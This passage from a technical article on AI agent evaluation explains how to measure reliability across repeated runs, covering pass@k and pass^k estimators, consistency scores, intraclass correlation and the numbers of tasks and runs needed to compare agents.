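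Some of this variation is realistic, because real customers also express the same request in different ways. But a simulated customer may forget an instruction or reveal something it was supposed to hide. Such a mistake looks like the agent's if you see only the score, as with some of GPT-5's failures in CAR-bench.

**Tools and websites.** Testers can restore τ-bench's airline database after each run, but not a live website. An agent looking for the cheapest eggs may find different prices on Tuesday than on Monday, and the right answer may have changed too. Bjarnason and colleagues mention tool execution and timing as possible causes of variation, but they didn't measure how much either contributes. Crashed servers and exhausted accounts can also end a run, and a later section discusses how to report those.

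Saved copies of websites make runs comparable, but they remove a difficulty that users will face. Testers who need both comparable runs and realistic conditions can compare agents on the saved copies and then run a smaller test on the live sites.

A grading program should give the same verdict every time it checks the same output. Sediqin and colleagues tested this for Agents' Last Exam by running each grader five times on the same saved work. The verdicts were identical on all 108 tasks they examined.

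Language models are less consistent. In the same study, GPT-5.5 voted three times on how serious a failure would be for each of 1,078 checks inside the graders, and all three votes agreed for 94.1% of them. Even a small error rate matters when an agent has to succeed on every run. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of good runs at random, an agent that never makes a mistake will appear to succeed in all five runs on only 86% of tasks.

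A majority vote among three copies of the same judge would reduce random errors but not bias, such as a preference for agents based on the judge's own family of models. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same runs by agents based on those two models. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge chose the agent based on its own family of models, and in 5% each chose the other agent.

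The overall quality score in AgentLens averages five ratings by a language model judge with the result of the fixed checks. Over the five runs of GLM-5.1, however, the fixed checks accounted for 60.5% of the variation in that score. This suggests that most of the variation came from whether the agent finished the work, not from changes in the judge's ratings.

**Silent model updates.** A company that hosts a model may change the software or hardware behind it without changing the model's name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their scaffold versions and recorded the model names, but they point out that no team using a hosted model can hold everything else constant. They found no sign of drift on the day they tested the larger model.

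Sonnet was much less stable in one set of runs on Agents' Last Exam than in the other. Sediqin and colleagues don't identify a cause, which could be an update, chance or some other difference.

Testers can look for updates to the service by repeating a small fixed set of tasks at regular intervals. More runs on the same afternoon won't reveal an update that happens the following week. When testers compare two agents, they should also alternate between them. If they test one on Monday and the other on Friday, a change in the service could look like a difference between the agents.

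### What to fix and what to keep

Testers can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. Grading the same saved trajectory several times shows how much the grader varies. Comparing runs in which the customer sent the same messages helps isolate the agent's variation, but this becomes difficult once the agent asks a question it didn't ask in earlier runs.

The choice of what to remove depends on whether real users would encounter it.

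| Source of variation | Belongs to | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Agent | Keep, at the temperature used for customers |
| Rounding and batching | Agent | Keep when testing, remove when tracing a fault |
| Different wording by the customer | Test, but realistic | Keep |
| A simulated customer who breaks its instructions | Test | Fix |
| A database still altered by an earlier run | Test | Fix by restoring it |
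| Changing websites | Agent's surroundings | Use saved copies to compare agents, then test live |
| Inconsistent or biased grading | Test | Fix |
| Silent model updates | Agent | Record the date and repeat some tasks regularly |

Removing too much of the variation between runs would make the test misleading. Suppose the airline's agent refuses a forbidden cancellation in 90% of ordinary conversations. If the airline fixes the seed, the order of the additions and every word the customer says, every run will end the same way, with either a refusal or a cancellation. The airline would then measure a success rate of 100% or 0%, even though one in ten customers who ask for such a cancellation gets a refund they aren't owed.

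## Which number should express reliability across runs?

Suppose an airline agent refuses a forbidden cancellation in 90% of conversations. If the same request comes up three times, the agent will refuse at least once 99.9% of the time and all three times 73% of the time. A company could accurately quote whichever of these three percentages suited it.

### Three ways to count success

Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Each is an average over tasks. If task t has success probability p_t and the runs are independent, then

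pass@1 = average of p_t

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p_t)^k

pass^k = average of p_t^k

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can generate several programs and keep one that passes the tests. The τ-bench paper (Yao et al.) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

Two agents with the same average score can differ sharply on the other two measures, as the earlier pair that averaged 50% did. In this example, both agents have a pass@1 of 60%.

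| | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task with probability 0.6 | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |

The second agent is better if somebody can pick out the good result from three attempts. The first is better if every attempt counts.

### Estimating them from a few runs

Testers have to estimate these numbers from c successes in n runs of each task. For any k up to n, the unbiased estimates for one task are

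pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. "Unbiased" means that the estimates would average out to the true value if testers repeated the whole exercise many times. The benchmark score is the average of the estimates over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs and the tester wants to estimate pass^3. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 0.4. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because every set of three runs includes at least one success.

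A common mistake in estimating pass^k is to raise the observed success rate to the power k. *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, an online explainer, does this with the formula (c/n)^k. For four successes in five runs and k = 3, the formula gives 0.8³ = 0.512 instead of 0.4.

| Successes in five runs | Unbiased pass^3 | Shortcut | Unbiased pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.9 |
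| 3 | 0.1 | 0.216 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.512 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains why the shortcut of cubing the observed success rate gives too high a result on average. With five runs, the shortcut is equivalent to drawing three results with replacement, so the same successful run can count two or three times. For a task with a true success rate of 0.5, pass^3, the probability that three runs all succeed, is 0.125, but the shortcut averages 0.2 with five runs. With 20 runs it averages 0.144, so the error shrinks as testers add runs.

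An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value for a single task, especially when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents with simulated users, considers an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. The pass^8 estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. One more success in the ten runs would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more would have raised it to 100%. These jumps average out over many tasks, but the estimate for a single task is weak evidence of the agent's reliability on that task.

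The formulas also assume that earlier runs don't affect later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this requires resetting the environment between runs. If the agent cancels reservation JK9O19 in the first run and nobody restores the database, the second run starts with the booking already cancelled, which makes it a different task.

### Averaging in the wrong order

Another mistake is to average the success rates over tasks and then raise the average to the power k. Suppose an agent's success rates on a benchmark's two tasks are 1.0 and 0.2. The correct pass^3 is the mean of the cubes, (1 + 0.008)/2 = 0.504, but the mistaken method gives the cube of the mean, 0.6³ = 0.216.

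This mistake makes pass^k too low unless every task has the same success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states that when success rates vary, the average of p^k is at least as large as the average rate to the power k. In that case, the same mistake makes pass@k too high. In the two-task example, the true pass@3 is 0.744, but calculating it from the average rate gives 0.936.

The error can be large on real benchmarks. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study of SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 with nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%. Calculating pass^5 and pass@5 from that figure would give 10% and 99%, but the correct estimates were 49.1% and 76.2%, respectively.

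If three customers bring three randomly chosen requests, the chance that the agent handles all of them correctly is the cube of pass@1, which is 21.6% for both of the 60% agents above. Pass^3 instead measures how likely the agent is to handle the same request correctly three times, so "three customers in a row" describes it correctly only if all three want the same thing.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes another mistake, in which a tester counts unit tests as runs in the pass@k formula. One agent submits a single program that passes four of its ten tests, and another submits a single program that passes two of five. Neither program works, but the formula gives the agents pass@5 scores of 97.6% and 100%, respectively.

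### From τ-bench to current agents

In the original τ-bench results (Yao et al., 2024), the best agent, GPT-4o, had a pass^1 (the same as pass@1) of 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail was below 25%. If GPT-4o had had the same chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and inconsistently or almost never on others.

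Newer models do much better on the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. *GRADUS* (2026) reports results averaged over its airline, retail and telecom tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 90% of runs and had a pass^3 of 82%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 86% and 76%. These results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because the tasks and k are different.

On harder benchmarks, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is still wide. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing hotel bookings and updating insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.7%, a pass@20 of 89.4% and a pass^20 of only 10.9%, so it could complete most of the tasks at least once but few of them every time. The true gaps are probably wider,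 because the pass^20 figures come from the shortcut formula, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a score of 0.36 instead of 0.

Rankings can also change with k. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports results for 11 models, each run eight times on every auditing task. The table shows eight of these models.

| Model | Pass^1 | Pass^3 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 54% | 44% |
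| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 22% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33% | 14% | 2% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 11% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 20% | 18% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest pass^1 of all 11 models but tied for third on pass^8. It resembles the agent that always solves the same tasks, while Kimi K3 is closer to the one that might succeed or fail at any task. A reader who saw only the first column would think the two models were equally good.

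### Measuring consistency separately from success

A low pass^k score can mean either that an agent rarely succeeds or that it doesn't repeat its successes. Several researchers have tried to measure the second problem separately.

Rabanser and colleagues use a consistency score of (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average it over tasks. The score comes from the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

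1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes half the time scores 0. The first of the two 60% agents therefore scores 1, and the second scores 0.04.

The consistency score is hard to interpret because it is squared, but it is closely related to how often two runs agree. Two runs of a task with success rate p have the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the score is twice that probability minus 1. For example, a task with a success rate of 0.8 scores only 0.36, even though two runs of it will agree 68% of the time.

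The consistency score is useful only when reported with pass@1, because an agent that does nothing may well score 1, and the score can fall when an agent improves. If a developer raises the success rate on a task from 0 to 0.5, the consistency score drops from 1 to 0, although most users would prefer the new version.

With few runs, the score is also too high on average. Putting the observed success rate from n runs into the formula adds 4p(1 − p)/n to the expected score. With five runs, a task with a true success rate of 0.5 averages 0.2 instead of 0. It can't score 0 in any set of five runs, because an odd number of runs can't split evenly between successes and failures. Testers can remove the bias by expanding the square to 1 − 4p + 4p² and using the unbiased pass^2 estimate for p². A single task can then get a negative score, but the average over many tasks will be right. Readers found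 a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated the calculation, so anyone reusing the formula should take it from the published paper.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k has the same weakness as the consistency score, because an agent that fails every run gets the best possible value. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, reports this gap and treats a smaller one as better. GLM-5.3-Flash has a gap of 23 points on the 48 tasks in the "go" class. On the 18 tasks in the "divert" class, it failed every run, so its gap is zero.

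Nguyen and colleagues divide pass^3 by pass@1 to avoid rewarding constant failure. If you pick a successful run at random, this ratio is the chance that two more runs of the same task would also succeed. The two 60% agents score 1 and 0.36.

But this ratio doesn't measure how many tasks an agent can solve. An agent that always solves the same one task in a hundred and never solves the others gets a perfect ratio. When Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with the whole task environment translated, Qwen3-235B had the highest ratio (0.63) but the lowest pass@1, while Kimi-K2.5 had the lowest ratio (0.59) but the highest pass@1. The ratios are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but choosing Qwen3-235B for its higher ratio would be a mistake in any case. Its ratio may be higher because it solved fewer of the difficult tasks on which success is hard to repeat.

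The easiest measure to understand is a count of the tasks an agent solved in every run, in some runs and in none. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, these counts were 22, 15 and 13, as reported earlier. They contain the same information as pass^k and pass@k when k equals the number of runs, but they make a consistently bad agent easy to spot, because its tasks all appear under "none".

The counts depend on the number of runs, however. A task with a success rate of 0.95 has a 77% chance of counting as "always" after five runs and a 36% chance after 20. A table of counts should therefore state the number of runs, since "always" means "in every run we observed". It is even better to publish the number of successes for every task, as *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) does for its 17 engineering problems with five runs each. Readers can then calculate the other measures themselves.

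### Do the runs need to follow the same route?

Two runs can both succeed while using different tools or the same tools in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues measure how similar the runs' actions are in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs in the two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. The other counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other (the Levenshtein distance) and divides by the length of the longer sequence. Both methods subtract the result from 1, so identical runs score 1.

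Suppose an airline agent looks up the customer, looks up the reservation and then cancels it. The table compares this run with two others.

| Other run | Agreement on actions used | Agreement on order |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the reservation first, then the customer, then cancels | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Looks up the customer, then cancels without reading the reservation | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The first difference is harmless, and the second could cost the airline a refund. Yet the measure of order scores the dangerous run higher, because it doesn't account for which steps matter. If the tester records only tool names, neither measure will detect that an agent made the same three calls but canceled the wrong reservation.

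In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) also separate the choice of actions from their order, and they propose giving more weight to differences late in a run. An agent often explores at the start to gather information, but they argue that uncertainty near the end indicates unreliable execution. This weighting makes sense for an airline agent, whose last action is often the one that changes a booking. It would work less well if an early mistake determined everything that followed.

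There is some evidence that agents are less accurate on questions where their actions vary more between runs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. Depending on the model, answers were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where it used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where it used four or more.

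Much of this difference comes from question difficulty, since hard questions lead to both more searching and more mistakes. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship weakened for three of the models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Varied routes are a reason to look more closely at a task, but they don't show that anything went wrong.

Whether to require the same route depends on the work. A coding agent that adds validation to a login form might start with the page, the server or the tests, and Rabanser and colleagues let testers leave route consistency out of the score when such flexibility is useful. A bank that has to show auditors how it handled each case will want less variety. Even then, checking the specific rule, such as "verify the customer's identity before changing the account", makes more sense than requiring two whole runs to match.

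### Retries with a checker

Pass@k is the right number when an agent can try several times, failed attempts do no harm, and something can reliably recognise a success. Writing a program against a thorough set of tests nearly meets these conditions, but cancelling a booking doesn't, because a second attempt can't undo a refund the airline has already paid.

Reliability depends on the checker as well as the agent. Suppose an agent writes a correct program in 20% of attempts and gets up to ten attempts. Its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, is 89%. But if the tests also accept 10% of the wrong programs, and the developer uses the first program that passes, the developer will get a correct program only 69% of the time and a wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

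A company also has to pay for failed attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts, including recovery and human review, by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $1 to run and $2 for an employee to review, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time costs $5 per success.

Without a checker, a developer can run the agent several times and see whether the answers agree. In Mehta's study, taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because models often repeated the same mistake. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points over a single run for three of the four models. Those three were right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, but they answered only 54% to 62% of all questions. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained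 only about one point.

An airline could use the same method by asking the agent for three recommendations before anyone changes the booking, and sending the case to its staff if the recommendations differ. This method wouldn't catch cases where the agent is consistently wrong, which made up 5.5% to 10% of the questions in Mehta's study.

### Unattended work

Pass^k suits a job that an agent repeats without supervision, when a single failure spoils the result. The natural choice for k is the number of times the job has to succeed. For example, an agent that reconciles the same accounts every night and succeeds 99% of the time has only a 74% chance of succeeding 30 nights in a row.

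In most customer-service work, by contrast, each customer brings a different request. If an airline receives 1,000 requests like those in the benchmark, each agent with a pass@1 of 60% will fail on about 400 of them, whatever its pass^k. A higher pass^k makes the failures more predictable, which helps only if the airline uses that predictability to decide which requests to send to its staff.

Yao and colleagues would probably object that fairness matters too, since two customers with the same ticket should get the same answer. That is a good reason for an airline to care about consistency even when the number of failures stays the same. But an agent can be perfectly consistent while wrongly refusing both customers.

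### Comparing models

Pass@1 averaged over several runs is the best main figure for a general comparison of models. It estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, doesn't require choosing k, and weights every run equally. Pass@k and pass^k can then help explain why models' scores differ.

Milletarì and Kundu, for example, compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks from the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The training raised pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. The difference in pass@5 was no longer statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions, while pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, rather than enabling it to solve new ones.

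The averages also hide changes on individual tasks. The observed success rate rose on 291 of the 507 tasks and fell on 126. Only 164 of these changes, counting both rises and falls, were statistically significant, and many of the others were small enough to be chance. Before switching, a company that relies on the older version should still check the tasks where the success rate fell.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k if a model relies more on its usual approach and stops trying unlikely ones that sometimes work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, therefore advises developers to use pass@1 for claims about deployment and pass@k for claims about capability, and to say so whenever they switch between them.

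### Choosing k

There is no standard value of k. Kirmayr and colleagues use 3 for CAR-bench, *WRIT* (2026) uses 4 for customer-service agents, and Li and colleagues use 20. Pass^k never increases with k, so a pass^20 of 50% is a stronger result than a pass^3 of 50%.

As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that an agent has any chance of solving, and pass^k approaches the share it never fails. An agent that refuses forbidden cancellations only 10% of the time still has a pass@32 of 97% on them. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for pass@k, which is still a very wide range, because larger values reward lucky guesses and make models harder to tell apart.

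If the intended use suggests a value of k, testers should choose it before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick the k at which their own agent ranks highest, which the auditing results suggest is possible. If no value stands out, they can report pass^k for every k up to the number of runs, as *FinancialAuditBench* does. It also helps to run each task more than k times. With exactly k runs, the pass^k estimate for a task is always 0 or 1, so an agent that failed once on that task gets the same score as one that failed every time.

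### What pass^k leaves out

Pass^k counts every failure equally, so an unexplained refusal lowers it as much as a refund the customer isn't owed. The airline can tell the two apart only if it also records what happened in the failed runs, for example by counting wrongful refunds per thousand requests.

Pass^k also covers only the requests in the test, so the airline has to add other wordings of a request as new tasks.

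## How many tasks and repeated runs does a claim need?

The number of tasks and runs needed depends on what the claim covers. "The new prompt raised the score on our 87 test tasks" is a claim about those tasks, so only luck in the runs can make it wrong. "The agent will succeed on 60% of our customers' requests" also covers untested requests, so an unlucky choice of tasks can make it wrong too.

### Two sources of error in a score

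Suppose a tester runs each of N tasks m times and averages the results. A single run of a task with success probability p_t has variance p_t(1 − p_t), and averaging m independent runs divides that variance by m. If the within-task variance σ_w² is the average of p_t(1 − p_t) across tasks, then randomness in the runs adds σ_w²/(Nm) to the variance of the overall score.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much p_t varies across all the tasks the designers might have chosen. The average p_t of N randomly chosen tasks has a variance of σ_b²/N. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

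variance of the score = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(Nm)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this kind of analysis to language models. For a claim about fixed tasks, the variance's first term disappears.

Sediqin and colleagues report a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040 for repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. As a realistic example, the table shows the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

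| Runs per task | For these 87 tasks | For new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.1 |

Running each task five times halves the standard error for the fixed tasks but barely reduces it for new tasks. Using the same 435 runs on 435 different tasks instead would lower the standard error for new tasks to 2.1 points.

Even the figures in the last column are optimistic, because they apply only if the designers picked the tasks at random, and no formula can measure the error from choosing them by hand.

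Testers often report the wrong one of these two errors. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for confidence intervals that include only the variation between runs. Such intervals suit readers who care about those exact tasks, as with a driving test whose questions are public. Most leaderboard readers want to know about the general ability the tasks are meant to measure, so they need intervals that also include the variation between tasks.

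Another common shortcut is the binomial formula, √(p(1 − p)/(Nm)), which treats every run as if it came from a different task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives an example where this overstates the standard error. A small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each and succeeded in about 19.5% of the 512 runs. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points, but calculating it from the variation within tasks gives only 1.01, because most tasks had the same result every time. In eight runs per task over two sessions, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10.

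Although the formula's standard error of 1.75 points is too high for a claim about the 128 tasks, it is too low for a claim about new tasks like them. For new tasks, the published figures imply a standard error of about 3.0 points.

### More tasks or more runs?

If the total number of runs B = Nm is fixed, the second term of the variance is σ_w²/B however the tester divides them among tasks. The first term shrinks as N grows, so the best way to estimate an average is to run as many different tasks as possible, once each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

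This rule ignores the cost of writing tasks. If a new task costs C_t to write and check, and a run costs C_r, the most economical number of runs per task is

m = √((C_t/C_r) × (σ_w²/σ_b²))

With the variances above, m is about five if a task costs 100 times as much as a run. Repeated runs are also necessary to measure pass^k and to find unstable tasks.

In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task gave identical results across repeated runs, and eight tasks accounted for most of the variation. Repeating only the unstable tasks saves runs, but choosing them after seeing the results can bias the score. Suppose a task has a success rate of 90%, and the tester runs it three times, then seven more if the results are mixed. There is a 73% chance that all three runs succeed, in which case the tester records 100%. On average, the recorded score will be 95%. The tester can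 avoid this bias by using the first runs only to decide how many more each task needs, and calculating the score from the new runs alone.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The ICC is also the correlation between two runs of the same task. An ICC of 1 means that each task always gives the same result, and an ICC of 0 means that knowing the task doesn't help predict the result. For Sonnet on the 87 tasks, it is 0.143/0.183, or 0.78.

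For estimating performance on new tasks, m runs of one task provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1) × ICC) runs of different tasks. With an ICC of 0.78, five runs of one task are equivalent to only 1.2 runs of different tasks, so the 435 runs in the example are equivalent to about 105 runs of different tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the ICC next to every success rate. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tools. The last column of the table, calculated from their variances, shows how often two runs of the same question would give different results.

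| GAIA level | Model | Success | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |

Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor reliability and one of 0.75 or more good. On the hardest questions (level 3), two runs of GPT-5 disagree about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o, yet the paper concludes that GPT-5 is far more consistent because its ICC is twice as high. GPT-4o's ICC is low there mainly because it fails nearly every question, which leaves little difference between questions to measure.

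Their advice to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves is too strict. Like the consistency score described earlier, the ICC can fall when an agent gets better, so it is more useful for planning a test than for judging an agent. On FRAMES, a test of combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 with search varied more between runs than GPT-4o with search, with an ICC of 0.50 compared with 0.74, but it scored 77% compared with 64%.

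Estimates of the ICC from a few runs also tend to be too high. For GPT-4o at level 3, the estimate was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs for levels 1 and 2 and at least 32 for level 3. Much of the drift occurs because they estimate the between-task variance from the observed averages, whose variance includes σ_w²/m from chance variation between runs. At level 1, this alone would raise GPT-4o's ICC from 0.56 to 0.64 with two runs, and the reported value was 0.65. Subtracting σ_w²/m from the variance of the observed averages removes this bias, so a tester can get a usable estimate from fewer runs if there are enough tasks.

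### Detecting a difference between two agents

Suppose a developer changes a prompt and wants to know whether the agent now does better on a fixed benchmark. Scores from repeated complete evaluations of each version have standard deviation σ. If the developer runs n evaluations of each version, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors, which a useless change would exceed only 5% of the time. If the true improvement Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, luck would push the observed difference below the threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (a "power" of 80%), Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives

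Δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), so n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues apply this formula to their coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviations there ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

| True improvement | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each number is how many evaluations each agent needs, and each evaluation covers 500 tasks. At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9,000 runs across both agents, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36,000. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs required. For the 2-point gain, raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the evaluations per agent from nine to 15.

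The formula assumes that the tester already knows σ and that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues found no significant departure from that shape in 11 of their 12 sets of scores, although ten scores per set allow only a weak check. A tester who has to estimate σ from the same few evaluations would need about ten of them instead of nine.

Results on individual tasks give a better estimate of σ, calculated as √(σ_w²/N), than a handful of overall scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks with five runs each, variance estimates from the five overall scores were about 500 times as variable as those from the task results. A developer who uses the task results also doesn't need ten full evaluations to plan the next one.

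The developer should fix n in advance. A developer who instead checks the results after every evaluation and stops as soon as the difference is significant has many chances to be fooled by luck, so the real false alarm rate will be well above 5%.

### Why both agents should attempt the same tasks

The calculation for Bjarnason and colleagues' agents covers only the benchmark's 500 tasks. To claim that one agent is also better on new tasks, a tester must account for how the choice of tasks affects the scores. Giving both agents the same tasks helps a great deal. If one agent gets harder tasks, the difference in difficulty looks like a difference in ability. An unusually hard set of shared tasks lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other.

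In symbols, the variance of the difference between agents A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks and fail on the same tasks. It is zero if each agent is tested on different tasks.

Suppose two versions of an agent both have the variances from the 87-task example, and their success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.9. The table shows roughly how many tasks a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement.

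| | One run per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each agent | 1,150 per agent | 950 per agent |
| Same tasks for both | 340 | 140 |

Testing both agents on the same tasks removes most of the error caused by differences in task difficulty, leaving random variation between runs as the main source of error. Repeated runs therefore help much more when comparing agents than when estimating one agent's score. They are worthwhile when tasks are scarce, but they increase the total number of runs, because 140 tasks with five runs each take 700 runs per agent instead of the 340 needed without repeats.

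A correlation of 0.9 is reasonable for two versions of the same agent. Results from different agents are less correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5 the number of tasks needed rises from 340 to 700. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, with one run per task, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about the same as that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N). For two agents near 50% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this is 2.2 points, so a difference in single-run scores has to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant.

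Wang also shows how pairing and averaging combine on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When Wang analyzes each model separately and uses one answer per problem, two models scoring near 50% have to differ by 11 points. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. In a comparison of two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five successive versions of each model.

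A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks can keep the pairing intact. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment on coding agents, ran 136 tasks four times each in every condition. It then drew 136 tasks at random with replacement, kept all the runs of each task drawn, and recalculated the difference between conditions. It repeated this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. Resampling individual runs instead would treat four attempts at one task as four separate tasks.

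That experiment was planned to have at least 80% power to detect a 10-point effect. The actual interval extended only 3.5 points on either side, which corresponds to 80% power for an effect of about 5 points. A cautiously planned experiment can be more sensitive than expected, but researchers can't count on this.

### Two paired tests on computer-use agents

An agent's average can rise because it improves slightly on many tasks or because it masters a few. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used two paired tests to distinguish these changes. They ran each of 361 tasks from OSWorld, in which an agent operates a desktop computer to edit documents or change settings, three times under each experimental condition.

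McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that got better with the number that got worse. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a task as solved only if all three runs succeed. If b tasks become solved after a change and c tasks stop being solved, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Tasks that stay the same don't affect it. The net gain alone isn't enough to judge a change. If 20 tasks improve and none get worse, χ² is 20, but if 120 improve and 100 get worse, the net gain is the same and χ² is only 1.8.

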